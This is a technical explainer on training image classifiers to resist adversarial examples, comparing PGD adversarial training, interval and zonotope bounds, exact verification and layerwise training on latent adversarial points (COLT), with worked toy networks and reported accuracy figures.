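# Training neural networks on adversarial points found inside relaxed regions: benefits and limits compared with verified bounds

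## What is robustness training, and why is the worst case not computed exactly?

Robustness training is a family of methods for training a neural network so that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. The problem came to light with image classifiers, which can misclassify a picture after an attacker alters it too slightly for a person to notice. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Ordinary training gives very little protection. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it got only 0.65% of the test images wrong. The error rose to 27.72% when an attack could shift every pixel by up to a tenth of the full brightness range, and to 99.57% when the limit was a fifth of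 the range.

Robustness training would ideally minimise the worst-case loss, the highest loss the network could have on any permitted version of a training image. Calculating it exactly takes far too much computation to do during training, so the following methods minimise substitutes. One established method searches for a version of each image on which the network does badly and trains on it. The other calculates a bound on how badly the network could do on any permitted version and trains to lower the bound. Newer methods combine the two. Some search first and then calculate a bound for a small box around the point found, and others train on a weighted average of the two losses. A search can also run inside the region that a bound calculation produces.

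### The min-max objective

A classifier passes its input through a stack of layers. A linear layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector $b$. Between linear layers sits the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. The last layer produces one score per class, and the highest score wins. A loss function then puts a number on how wrong the scores are. The usual choice is cross-entropy. With $s_y$ for the score of the right class and $s_i$ for the scores of its rivals, it equals

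$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{\,s_i-s_y}\Big).$$

The loss approaches zero as the correct class's score rises further above the others. If any other class scores at least as high as the correct one, the sum is at least 1 and the loss is at least $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), so a loss below $\ln 2$ guarantees a correct classification.

Now fix a distance $\varepsilon$. The perturbation ball $B(x)$ around an input $x$ is the set of all inputs in which no coordinate differs from $x$ by more than $\varepsilon$. For images the coordinates are pixel values, and the "ball" is really a cube. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of robustness training as

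$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over labelled data. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss: the highest loss the network has anywhere in the ball. The outer minimum is training. What makes the formula attractive is that a low worst-case loss is already a guarantee. If the highest loss in the ball is under $\ln 2$, no input in the ball fools the network. The trouble is that the loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks, and reaching the top of one of them gives no information about the height of the rest.

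### Searching for a bad input

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the step

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{B(x)}\Big(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction of input change that raises the loss fastest, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge. PGD increases the loss, but its name includes "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. Adversarial training then updates the weights using $x_{adv}$, the point PGD found, instead of the clean image.

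Since $x_{adv}$ is one point in the ball, its loss cannot exceed the maximum, so PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. How far this bound falls below the maximum is an empirical question, and early evidence suggested that the gap was small. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that gradient methods can reliably solve the inner problem in practice, but granted that isolated higher maxima might exist.

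Gowal and colleagues show an example of such a peak. Their network still classifies a handwritten eight as an eight after 200 PGD steps and ten restarts, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found a version that the network classifies as a two. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compares PGD with an exact method over whole test sets. PGD missed adversarial examples for a larger share of images as $\varepsilon$ grew, and it was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball.

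### Enclosing every possible output

The other remedy computes an upper bound on the maximum. The values a layer can take as the input ranges over the ball form its reachable set, whose shape gets complicated after a few ReLUs. A relaxation replaces this set with a simpler region that contains it and usually other points too. If even the worst point in the larger region doesn't cause a misclassification, no reachable point does. Wong and Kolter (2018) built a training method on this argument in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*.

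Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the cheapest version. The region is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Describe the box by its centre $c$ and its radius $r$, starting from $c=x$ and $r=\varepsilon$ in every coordinate. A linear layer turns it into a new box with

$$c' = Wc+b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix with every entry made positive. The absolute values are there because a weighted sum strays furthest when each input moves in the direction that its own weight's sign favours. For a ReLU, take the bounds $l=c-r$ and $u=c+r$ and replace them with $\max(0,l)$ and $\max(0,u)$. At the output, combine the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest possible score of every rival and feed these into the loss. The result is never below the worst-case loss, and a loss with that property is called sound. The whole calculation costs about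 as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

A tiny network from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, makes the weakness of boxes visible. It has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2),\quad v=-h_1-h_2.$$

The task is to prove that the output $v$ always stays above −5. This is true because $h_1+h_2$ equals $|x_1+x_2|$, which is at most 4, so $v$ never drops below −4. IBP cannot prove it because it bounds both hidden neurons between 0 and 4, and therefore $v$ between −8 and 0. For $v$ to reach −8, both neurons would have to equal 4 at once, but whenever one is positive the other is zero. The pair (4, 4) is a spurious point, meaning that it lies in the relaxed region but no permitted input produces it. *Certified Training* (Müller,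 Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar small example, in which the rival class always scores at least 0.3 below the correct one, but the box bound allows it to score up to 0.6 above.

Boxes are inaccurate here because they ignore dependencies between neurons, which a zonotope can represent. A zonotope is the set of all points $a+A\cdot e$, where $a$ is a centre, the columns of $A$ are directions of movement ("generators"), and every entry of $e$ lies between −1 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, a 2026 paper on comparing network runs, describes reaching these points by starting at the centre and sliding along each generator by any amount in that range.

 

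Linear layers do no damage to a zonotope, as *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) points out: the new centre is $Wa+b$, the new generators are $WA$, and the result is exact. Two neurons that depend on the same entry of $e$ go on depending on it. The loss of precision comes at the ReLU, and only at an unstable one, whose input can be negative or positive within the region. There the ReLU's bent line needs a cover. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives a parallelogram for the purpose. For an input $p$ between $l$ and $u$, set $\lambda=u/(u-l)$ and replace the ReLU's output with

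$$\lambda p-\frac{\lambda l}{2}-\frac{\lambda l}{2}\,e_{new},$$

where $e_{new}$ is a fresh entry between −1 and 1.

In the toy network, $x_1=2e_1$ and $x_2=2e_2$. Both ReLU inputs range from −4 to 4, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$, and the rule gives $h_1=e_1+e_2+1+e_3$ and $h_2=-e_1-e_2+1+e_4$. The $e_1$ and $e_2$ terms cancel in the sum, leaving $v=-2-e_3-e_4$, which lies between −4 and 0, so the property is proved. However, each unstable ReLU adds a generator. A zonotope is also not always tighter than a box, since this one lets $h_1$ fall to −2, a value no ReLU can output.

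### Exact answers and their cost

A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves that the network is right throughout the ball or produces a counterexample. One way to build it is mixed-integer programming, which optimises over linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable ReLU $h=\max(0,p)$, with $l\le p\le u$, by adding a switch $z$ that is either 0 or 1:

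$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge p,\quad h\le u z,\quad h\le p-l(1-z).$$

The constraints force a ReLU's output $h$ to be 0 when its binary variable $z$ is 0, and to equal its input $p$ when $z$ is 1. A stable ReLU, whose input keeps the same sign across the whole ball, needs no binary variable. The rest of the network is already linear. The solver then searches the ball for an input at which another class scores higher than the correct one. If the constraints have no solution, no such input exists, and the prediction is proven robust within the ball.

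Branch and bound reaches the same result by dividing the problem. It first tries a fast relaxation on the whole ball. If the bound is too loose, it splits the ball, or splits an unstable ReLU into its "off" and "on" cases, and bounds each part separately. It sets aside the parts whose bounds are good enough and splits the rest again. One split is enough for the toy network. The output is $-(x_1+x_2)$ where $x_1+x_2\ge0$ and $x_1+x_2$ where $x_1+x_2\le0$, and neither goes below −4. But $n$ unstable ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations of "off" and "on" cases.

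A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid that growth in general, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for every instance would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows the hardness by building a network from a logical formula made of $m$ clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. Each true-or-false variable gets an input between 0 and 1, and each clause gets four ReLUs. The network's highest output over all inputs is then exactly $(m-k)/3$, where $k$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Computing the maximum exactly therefore decides whether the formula has a solution, which is the NP-hard problem 3SAT.

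The problem is hard even for small networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the original hardness proof and showed that the problem is already hard with one hidden layer and one output, though it becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows hardness for networks only four neurons wide with a single input. Even an exact solver for the inner maximum would not make training easy. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that finding weights that are robust on just one input belongs to a class of problems that complexity theorists believe to be harder still.

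These results concern the worst networks someone could construct, and Soltanalian says explicitly that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard cases. Timings are better evidence for typical networks. On a small convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.52 seconds per image on eight processors. The same architecture trained with PGD averaged 135.74 seconds, even with a 20-minute cut-off. The main difference was the number of possibly unstable ReLUs, about 121 per image in the first network and 546 in the second.

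At those rates, one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about 59 hours for the first network and 94 days for the second. Gowal and colleagues report 8.5 seconds per pass for PGD training of that architecture on one graphics card, and 3.5 seconds for IBP. Training needs many passes, and the verifier's previous results no longer apply after each weight update. The verifier's times are also for a yes-or-no answer, which gives less information than the maximum loss that the objective requires.

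Verifiers have improved much since then. The winner of this year's international competition, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound, and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Still, the organisers' report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), calls verification an open problem, and the rules allow time budgets such as 3.6 minutes for each of 100 inputs. That is workable for checking a network after training but far too slow inside the training loop. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned training settings in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, complete verification took too much computation to run even once per candidate configuration, so they used a bound that is faster to compute as a proxy.

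### What "certified training" minimises

The phrase "certified training" is easy to misread as training on the exact worst case. Normally it means training on a sound upper bound, and often a loose one. For any input the order is

$$L(x_{adv})\;\le\;\max_{x'\in B(x)}L(x')\;\le\;L_{relaxed}.$$

Searching for adversarial points gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, a sound relaxation gives an upper bound, and only exact verification determines the value itself. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes how, in practice, PGD-trained networks resist attacks well but cannot be verified in a reasonable time, whereas networks trained on bounds are easy to verify but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tightening the bound does not necessarily solve this, since training with looser bounds can produce better networks.

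Training a network to lower its IBP loss also tightens the IBP bound, which is very loose on an arbitrary network. On their MNIST network at $\varepsilon=0.3$, Gowal and colleagues bounded the error at 8.21% with IBP alone and at 8.05% with mixed-integer programming. They trained on a blend of the IBP loss and the ordinary loss on the clean image, with half the final weight on the ordinary loss. Some newer methods called certified training use losses that are not upper bounds.

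### Three accuracies

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share on which a given attack finds no error. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved the classification correct throughout the perturbation ball.

True robustness, the share of test inputs with no error anywhere in the ball, is at least the certified accuracy, because an input with a valid proof has no adversarial example. It is at most the adversarial accuracy, because an input with no adversarial example survives every attack. Tjeng and colleagues measured all of these quantities on four MNIST networks of the same small design, each trained with Wong and Kolter's bound for a different $\varepsilon$. Their verifier determined whether each test image had an adversarial example, so the true robustness of these networks is known.

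| $\varepsilon$ | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy (PGD) | True robustness (complete verifier) | Certified accuracy (relaxation only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, either estimate is accurate enough. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, PGD overestimates robustness by almost ten percentage points, and the relaxation underestimates it by more than thirteen.

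Certified accuracy thus depends on the verifier as well as the network. One of Gowal and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has a certified accuracy of 44.12% by IBP and 50.02% by mixed-integer programming. Time limits also affect the result, because an undecided input usually counts as a failure. For the PGD-trained MNIST network that took 135.74 seconds per image, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.21% of the test images and proved that the error was at most 7.21%, which left 3% of the images undecided.

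## What does a point found inside a relaxed region prove?

A point found inside a relaxed region proves almost nothing on its own. An attack on the input gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a sound relaxation gives an upper bound. Hybrid training methods run the attack inside the relaxation. They enclose everything a hidden layer could output, then search that region for a point that gives the rest of the network a high loss, usually called a latent adversarial example. This loss can be useful to train on, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

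### Why the bound disappears

Cut the network at a hidden layer. Let $S$ be the reachable set there and $R$ the relaxed region around it. For activations $h$, let $g(h)$ be the best rival's score minus the right class's score, so that a positive $g$ means a misclassification. A search inside $R$ returns some point $\hat h$. Two inequalities hold:

$$\max_{h\in S} g(h)\;\le\;\max_{h\in R} g(h),\qquad g(\hat h)\;\le\;\max_{h\in R} g(h).$$

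The left inequality holds because $R$ contains $S$, and the right one because $\hat h$ is a single point of $R$. Both have the same upper end, but this doesn't establish which of their lower ends is larger.

An ordinary attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss because the point it returns is a permitted input. A latent adversarial example might not correspond to any input, so it doesn't guarantee such a bound.

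A little rearranging shows what decides the sign of the error:

$$g(\hat h)-\max_{S} g=\underbrace{\Big(\max_{R} g-\max_{S} g\Big)}_{\text{looseness of the region}}-\underbrace{\Big(\max_{R} g-g(\hat h)\Big)}_{\text{shortfall of the search}}.$$

Neither the looseness of the relaxation nor the shortfall of the search can be negative. The found value is an ordinary lower bound if there is no looseness, and a sound upper bound if there is no shortfall, though showing that there is none takes a separate argument about the search. When both errors are present, the found value is too high if the looseness is larger and too low if the shortfall is larger. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, designed their method TAPS so that the two errors would partly cancel, and they describe the resulting estimates as more precise but "not necessarily sound".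 Such estimates are reasonable for training, which can use an estimate that is close on average, but a proof has to hold for the particular input in question.

### A robust network with a bad point in its box

Take one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and two classes. In what can be called the sum network,

$$g=h_1+h_2-1.5.$$

One hidden neuron is always zero and the other equals $|x|$, so $g = |x|-1.5$. Its maximum is −0.5, so the network is robust on the whole interval. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{g})$, which rises with $g$, so every comparison below also holds for the loss. The worst-case loss is 0.47, which is below $\ln 2$.

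The reachable set is an L formed by the two edges of the unit square that meet at (0, 0). The IBP box is the entire square, and its far corner (1, 1) gives $g=+0.5$ and a loss of 0.97. No input reaches that corner, because $x$ would have to be both 1 and −1. The corner is a spurious point that makes a robust network look vulnerable.

A search in the square starts at (0, 0) and takes steps of 0.1. The gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so each step raises both neurons by 0.1 and $g$ by 0.2. After two steps the search is at (0.2, 0.2), where $g=-1.1$ and the loss is 0.29. This value of $g$ is 0.6 below the true maximum, because the search is 1.6 short of the box's maximum, which is only 1.0 too high. After five steps $g$ is −0.5, which happens to equal the true maximum, and after ten steps it is +0.5. The estimate goes from too low to too high only because the search runs longer. Every point after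 the start is spurious, including those that give values of $g$ below the true maximum.

A zonotope does better here. Put $x=e_1$. Both ReLU inputs range from −1 to 1, so the parallelogram rule gives

$$h_1=\tfrac12 e_1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14 e_2,\qquad h_2=-\tfrac12 e_1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14 e_3.$$

The $e_1$ terms cancel in the sum, leaving $\tfrac12+\tfrac14(e_2+e_3)$, which is at most 1. The bound on $g$ is therefore exactly −0.5. The zonotope still contains spurious points, such as (0.5, 0.5), but $g$ doesn't exceed its true maximum at any of them, so a search inside the zonotope can underestimate that maximum but not overestimate it. Whether this holds depends on the output as well as the region. For $g=-h_1-0.2$, the true maximum is −0.2, and the box gives exactly that bound. In the zonotope, $h_1$ can fall to −0.5, so $g$ can reach +0.3.

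Writing the network differently cannot entirely avoid spurious points. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) recall a proof that no ReLU network computing $|x|$ has exact interval bounds on every input interval. Tighter relaxations can be exact for $|x|$, but they show that with two inputs, even $\max(x,y)$ has no finite ReLU network that the tightest neuron-by-neuron relaxation analyses exactly. They also cite an earlier result that any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are accurate to within any chosen error.

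The gap between robust and provably robust can still be wide for simple networks. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, put points on a line two units apart and labelled them alternately −1 and +1. A network with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly. But with nine or more points, IBP cannot prove robustness within a distance of 0.5 around each point for any such network.

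### A vulnerable network with no bad point found

Keep the same hidden layer and change the output to

$$g=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-0.9)-0.2.$$

This threshold network fails on real inputs. At $x=1$, $g$ is +0.1, and it is positive for every $x$ above about 0.967. The failing inputs make up less than 2% of the interval.

The IBP box allows $h_1$ to reach 1, so its bound on $g$ is +0.1, and IBP correctly gives no certificate. A gradient search can miss this point. Wherever $h_1$ is below 0.9, the outer ReLU is off, $g$ is constant at −0.2, and the gradient is zero, so a search that starts there never moves. A search that starts above 0.9 climbs straight to $h_1=1$. A uniform random start in the box falls below 0.9 with probability 0.9, so ten independent starts all miss with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

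An attack on the input would do worse in this case. Only 5% of the interval from −1 to 1 lies above 0.9, so ten random inputs all miss with probability 0.60. Searching a hidden layer can therefore find a real weakness that an input attack misses. More restarts also help, since fifty starts in the box all miss only about once in 200 tries. But restarts quickly become less effective as layers get larger. If a failure needed five independent neurons to start above 0.9 together, only one random start in 100,000 would succeed.

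| | Sum network | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum of $g$ | −0.5, robust | +0.1, not robust |
| IBP bound | +0.5, no proof | +0.1, no proof |
| Search in the box, at its best | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Search in the box, at its worst in the examples above | −1.1 | −0.2 |

The signs in the two columns match in every row except the first. The search results alone are not enough to tell the robust network from the vulnerable one.

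A positive $g$ at a found point may be a false alarm, as it is at (1, 1) in the sum network. But a spurious point can still indicate a real failure. In the threshold network, $g$ ignores $h_2$, so a search that starts at (0.95, 0.4) ends at (1, 0.4). No input produces that pair, but $x=1$ produces (1, 0), which has the same $g$ and is therefore a real failure.

A negative $g$ at the end of a search proves even less. It shows only that the network is right at the points the search visited, some of which may not correspond to inputs. A negative upper bound over the entire region would prove robustness, and the zonotope gives such a bound for the sum network. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) treat the question as undecided when a bound fails to exclude a misclassification. This is the correct way to read the IBP bounds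 on both networks.

Sound bounds and input attacks each make only one kind of mistake. Wong and Kolter describe a detector built on their outer bound that flags every adversarial example but may also flag harmless inputs. An attack on the input can miss adversarial examples, but every one it finds is real. A search in a relaxed region can make both mistakes, missing adversarial examples and flagging harmless inputs. Fan and Li (2020) therefore warn in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* that a smaller latent adversarial loss does not necessarily mean better certified robustness.

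A found point is real if some input in the perturbation ball produces it. At the first hidden layer, testing this means looking for an input that satisfies a set of linear conditions: it must lie in the ball, give each ReLU with a positive target exactly that value, and give each ReLU with a target of zero a value of zero or less. At deeper layers, the test must also consider whether each earlier ReLU is on or off, and these are the same cases that make exact verification require so much computation.

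Some attacks use hidden layers but still search only real inputs. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, trained an extra classifier on the output of an intermediate layer, then altered the image to raise that classifier's loss. Several defences that had looked strong under ordinary PGD did much worse against these images. Since the attack changes pixels and uses the hidden layer only to choose how to change them, every misclassified image it finds is a genuine counterexample.

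### Why searches miss the maximum

Zero gradients like those in the threshold network have several causes. Cross-entropy flattens out when the network is very confident. At $g=-20$, for instance, $1+e^{g}$ rounds to 1 in single-precision arithmetic, so the computed loss is zero. Yu and colleagues name this saturation as one reason gradient attacks have trouble converging. A designer can also add flat regions deliberately, as in the staircase function described in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). Even large gradients can point an attack in the wrong direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes networks built from differentiable operations in which following the gradient does not lead to the highest loss.

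An input search can also get stuck at a local maximum. Suppose the sum network gave $h_2$ half its weight, so that $g=h_1+0.5h_2-1.5$. A search that starts at a negative $x$ stops at $x=-1$, where $g=-1$, even though $x=1$ gives $g=-0.5$. In the IBP box, $g$ is linear in $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the search is easier and ends at $(1, 1)$ from any start, but no input produces that point.

A search may fail because it is too short. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) includes a network with an accuracy of 73% under a one-step attack and 0% under PGD, with the same limit on pixel changes. Another network had an accuracy of 73.5% under PGD but only 39% under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) points to two published defences that were evaluated with just 7 and 10 steps of PGD. It also reports a bug in the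 PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, which returned the last point of the search even when an earlier one had fooled the network.

With three or more classes, the point with the highest loss may also be one that the network classifies correctly, even when other points are misclassified. Suppose that at one point two wrong classes each score 0.1 below the right class, while at another, one scores 0.2 above it and the other 3 below. The cross-entropy loss is 1.03 at the first point, which the network classifies correctly, and 0.82 at the second, which it misclassifies. A perfect search for the highest loss would therefore return the first point. Mao and colleagues illustrate this failure with a search that finds the highest-loss point but overlooks two misclassifications.

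Some of these faults can be detected by removing the distance limit and running the attack again, as Pintor and colleagues suggest. With no limit, inputs of every class are within reach, so an attack that still fails must be stuck. This test would catch the failure on the threshold network, because a search starting below 0.9 doesn't move even without a limit. They add that passing all their checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

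In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid counterexamples in 26 small networks by training them to misclassify chosen points near the edge of the perturbation ball while resisting attacks everywhere else. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 were found by neither AutoAttack nor a PGD search with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. In the two networks where they measured the distance, with perturbation radii of 0.5 and 0.2, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly. These results show that we cannot, in general, infer robustness from a long failed search. They provide little evidence about how often ordinary training produces such hidden counterexamples, because the networks are artificial and have at most 75 inputs.

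The same benchmark also exposed errors in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which wrongly certified some of these networks as robust at inputs with known counterexamples. For two of the three, Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a shared library that mishandled one type of pooling layer, and the library's developers fixed it. A sound method gives a guarantee only if the code implements it correctly, which is why *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of the benchmark in which every instance has a counterexample.

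### A defence that fell from 62% to 11%

The defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" is an example of how far adversarial accuracy can fall without any change to the network. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several hidden layers, and combines them with a rule based on sorting. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with its inventors' code and let attacks shift each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on 100 CIFAR-10 test images.

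There were signs that this figure was too high. The loss surface was full of spikes, largely because of the random noise. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the network's last layer with one that guaranteed every input had an adversarial example nearby, but the original evaluation's attack found one for only 60% of inputs.

They then strengthened the attack in stages, using only existing techniques. PGD with 500 steps cut accuracy to 54.0%. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when they designed the images against a copy of the network that used a plain average instead of the sorting rule, then tested them on the real network. Averaging gradients over many draws of the noise lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the same attack cut accuracy from 47.9% to 13.8%.

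The attackers' own first results were wrong because a bug in their evaluation produced changes up to ten times larger than the limit. In the corrected version, they saved the final images to disk and used a separate script to evaluate them against the original defence.

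## How does layer-by-layer training on such points work?

Layer-by-layer training begins as ordinary adversarial training. It then freezes the first layer, encloses everything that layer could output in a relaxed region, and trains the remaining layers on latent adversarial examples from that region. It then freezes the next layer and repeats the process. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced the method as convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT) and reported a certified accuracy of 60.5% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, compared with 54.0% for the best competing method.

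Researchers had already trained image classifiers against changes to their hidden layers. *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (2017) did so mainly to stop very deep networks from fitting their training images too closely. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, found that small changes to hidden activations easily fooled networks that adversarial training had made robust at the input. They fine-tuned the networks against such changes. But permitted inputs might be unable to cause some of these small changes, and might cause larger ones. COLT instead calculates its hidden region from the perturbation ball.

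### Between the first region and the last

Take a network with $n$ layers. Let $C_0$ be the perturbation ball, $C_j$ the relaxed region after layer $j$, and $f_j$ the part of the network that comes after layer $j$. For each $j$ there is a training problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{h\in C_j} L(f_j(h),y)\Big].$$

Balunovic and Vechev's main observation is that adversarial training and sound training are the two ends of this family. With $j=0$, the maximum is over inputs, which PGD training approximates. With $j=n$, no layers remain and the maximum is over the output scores in the last region, as in sound training. Choosing a region in between gives an intermediate training problem.

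The choices also have an order. Each region $C_{j+1}$ contains everything that layer $j+1$ can produce from points in $C_j$, so for a fixed network

$$\max_{h\in C_0}L(f_0(h),y)\;\le\;\max_{h\in C_1}L(f_1(h),y)\;\le\;\dots\;\le\;\max_{h\in C_n}L(h,y).$$

The first term is the worst-case loss, and every later term is an upper bound on it. Moving the search deeper can raise the true maximum but never lower it, because each unstable ReLU on the way can add spurious points. If the search stops short of the maximum, the loss it finds is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

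### The stages

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, reran COLT on a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 250 neurons and an output layer. Training had four stages:

1. Search the perturbation ball and update all five layers.
2. Freeze layer 1, search $C_1$ and update layers 2 to 5.
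3. Freeze layer 2 as well, search $C_2$ and update layers 3 to 5.
4. Freeze layer 3 as well, search $C_3$ and update the last two layers.

Each stage took 200 passes through the training images, and each search took eight steps. The method never reaches the last region because no weights would be left to update.

The loss has some further parts, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, set out in full. With $j$ layers frozen, COLT minimises the average over the training data of

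$$\kappa\Big[\max_{h\in C_j}L(f_j(h),y)+\rho_j\sum_i\max(0,-l_i)\max(0,u_i)\Big]+(1-\kappa)\max_{h\in C_{j-1}}L(f_{j-1}(h),y),$$

plus a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The number $\kappa$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the first part of each stage, so the network moves gradually from the previous region to the new one. In the first stage the "previous region" is just the clean image.

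The sum penalizes unstable ReLUs in layer $j+1$, the next layer to be frozen. Stable ReLUs contribute nothing, while an unstable one contributes $|l_i|u_i$, where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper bounds on the input to neuron $i$. This is the area of the parallelogram that covers the ReLU in the zonotope calculation. An input range from −4 to 4 gives an area of 16, while the equally wide range from −1 to 7 gives 7.

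COLT also trains on larger perturbations than it aims to certify. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the training radius was between 1.05 and 1.512 times the target radius. It shrank from stage to stage, as did the weight $\rho_j$ on the penalty.

### Searching inside a zonotope

PGD's projection step is trivial for a box because each neuron has its own limits. For a zonotope $a+A\cdot e$, projection means finding the nearest point in the region, which requires solving a separate optimisation problem over all the entries of $e$ for every image at every step.

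COLT avoids the problem by searching over $e$ instead of $h$. The entries of $e$ only have to stay between −1 and 1, so the allowed region is a cube again. The update that Xu and colleagues give is

$$e\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(e+\alpha A^{\top}\nabla_h L,\,-1,\,1\big),\qquad h=a+A\cdot e,$$

where "clip" replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. The factor $A^{\top}$ comes from the chain rule and converts the gradient for $h$ into a gradient for $e$. The substitution loses nothing, because every $e$ in the cube gives a point in the zonotope and every point in the zonotope comes from some $e$.

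The sum network from earlier shows the effect. Its zonotope has $h_1=\tfrac12e_1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14e_2$ and $h_2=-\tfrac12e_1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14e_3$, and its output is $g=h_1+h_2-1.5$. The search starts at $e=(0,0,0)$, where $g=-1$, and takes steps with $\alpha=1$ that increase $g$ directly. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $(1,1)$, and multiplying it by $A^{\top}$ gives $(0,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. The first entry is zero because changing $e_1$ raises one neuron by as much as it lowers the other. After four steps $e_2$ and $e_3$ reach 1, and clipping keeps them there. The search ends at $h=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ with $g=-0.5$, the true maximum. In the IBP box, the search on the same network reached $(1,1)$, where $g=+0.5$.

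### Bounds without the full matrix

The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 32,768 neurons and an image has 3,072 pixel values, so the full matrix $A$ would hold about 100 million numbers for a single image, before the ReLUs add their own columns. The search doesn't need to write out $A$, because it is built from the weights of successive layers and the ReLU scalings between them. A program can therefore calculate $A\cdot e$ by passing $e$ through one layer at a time.

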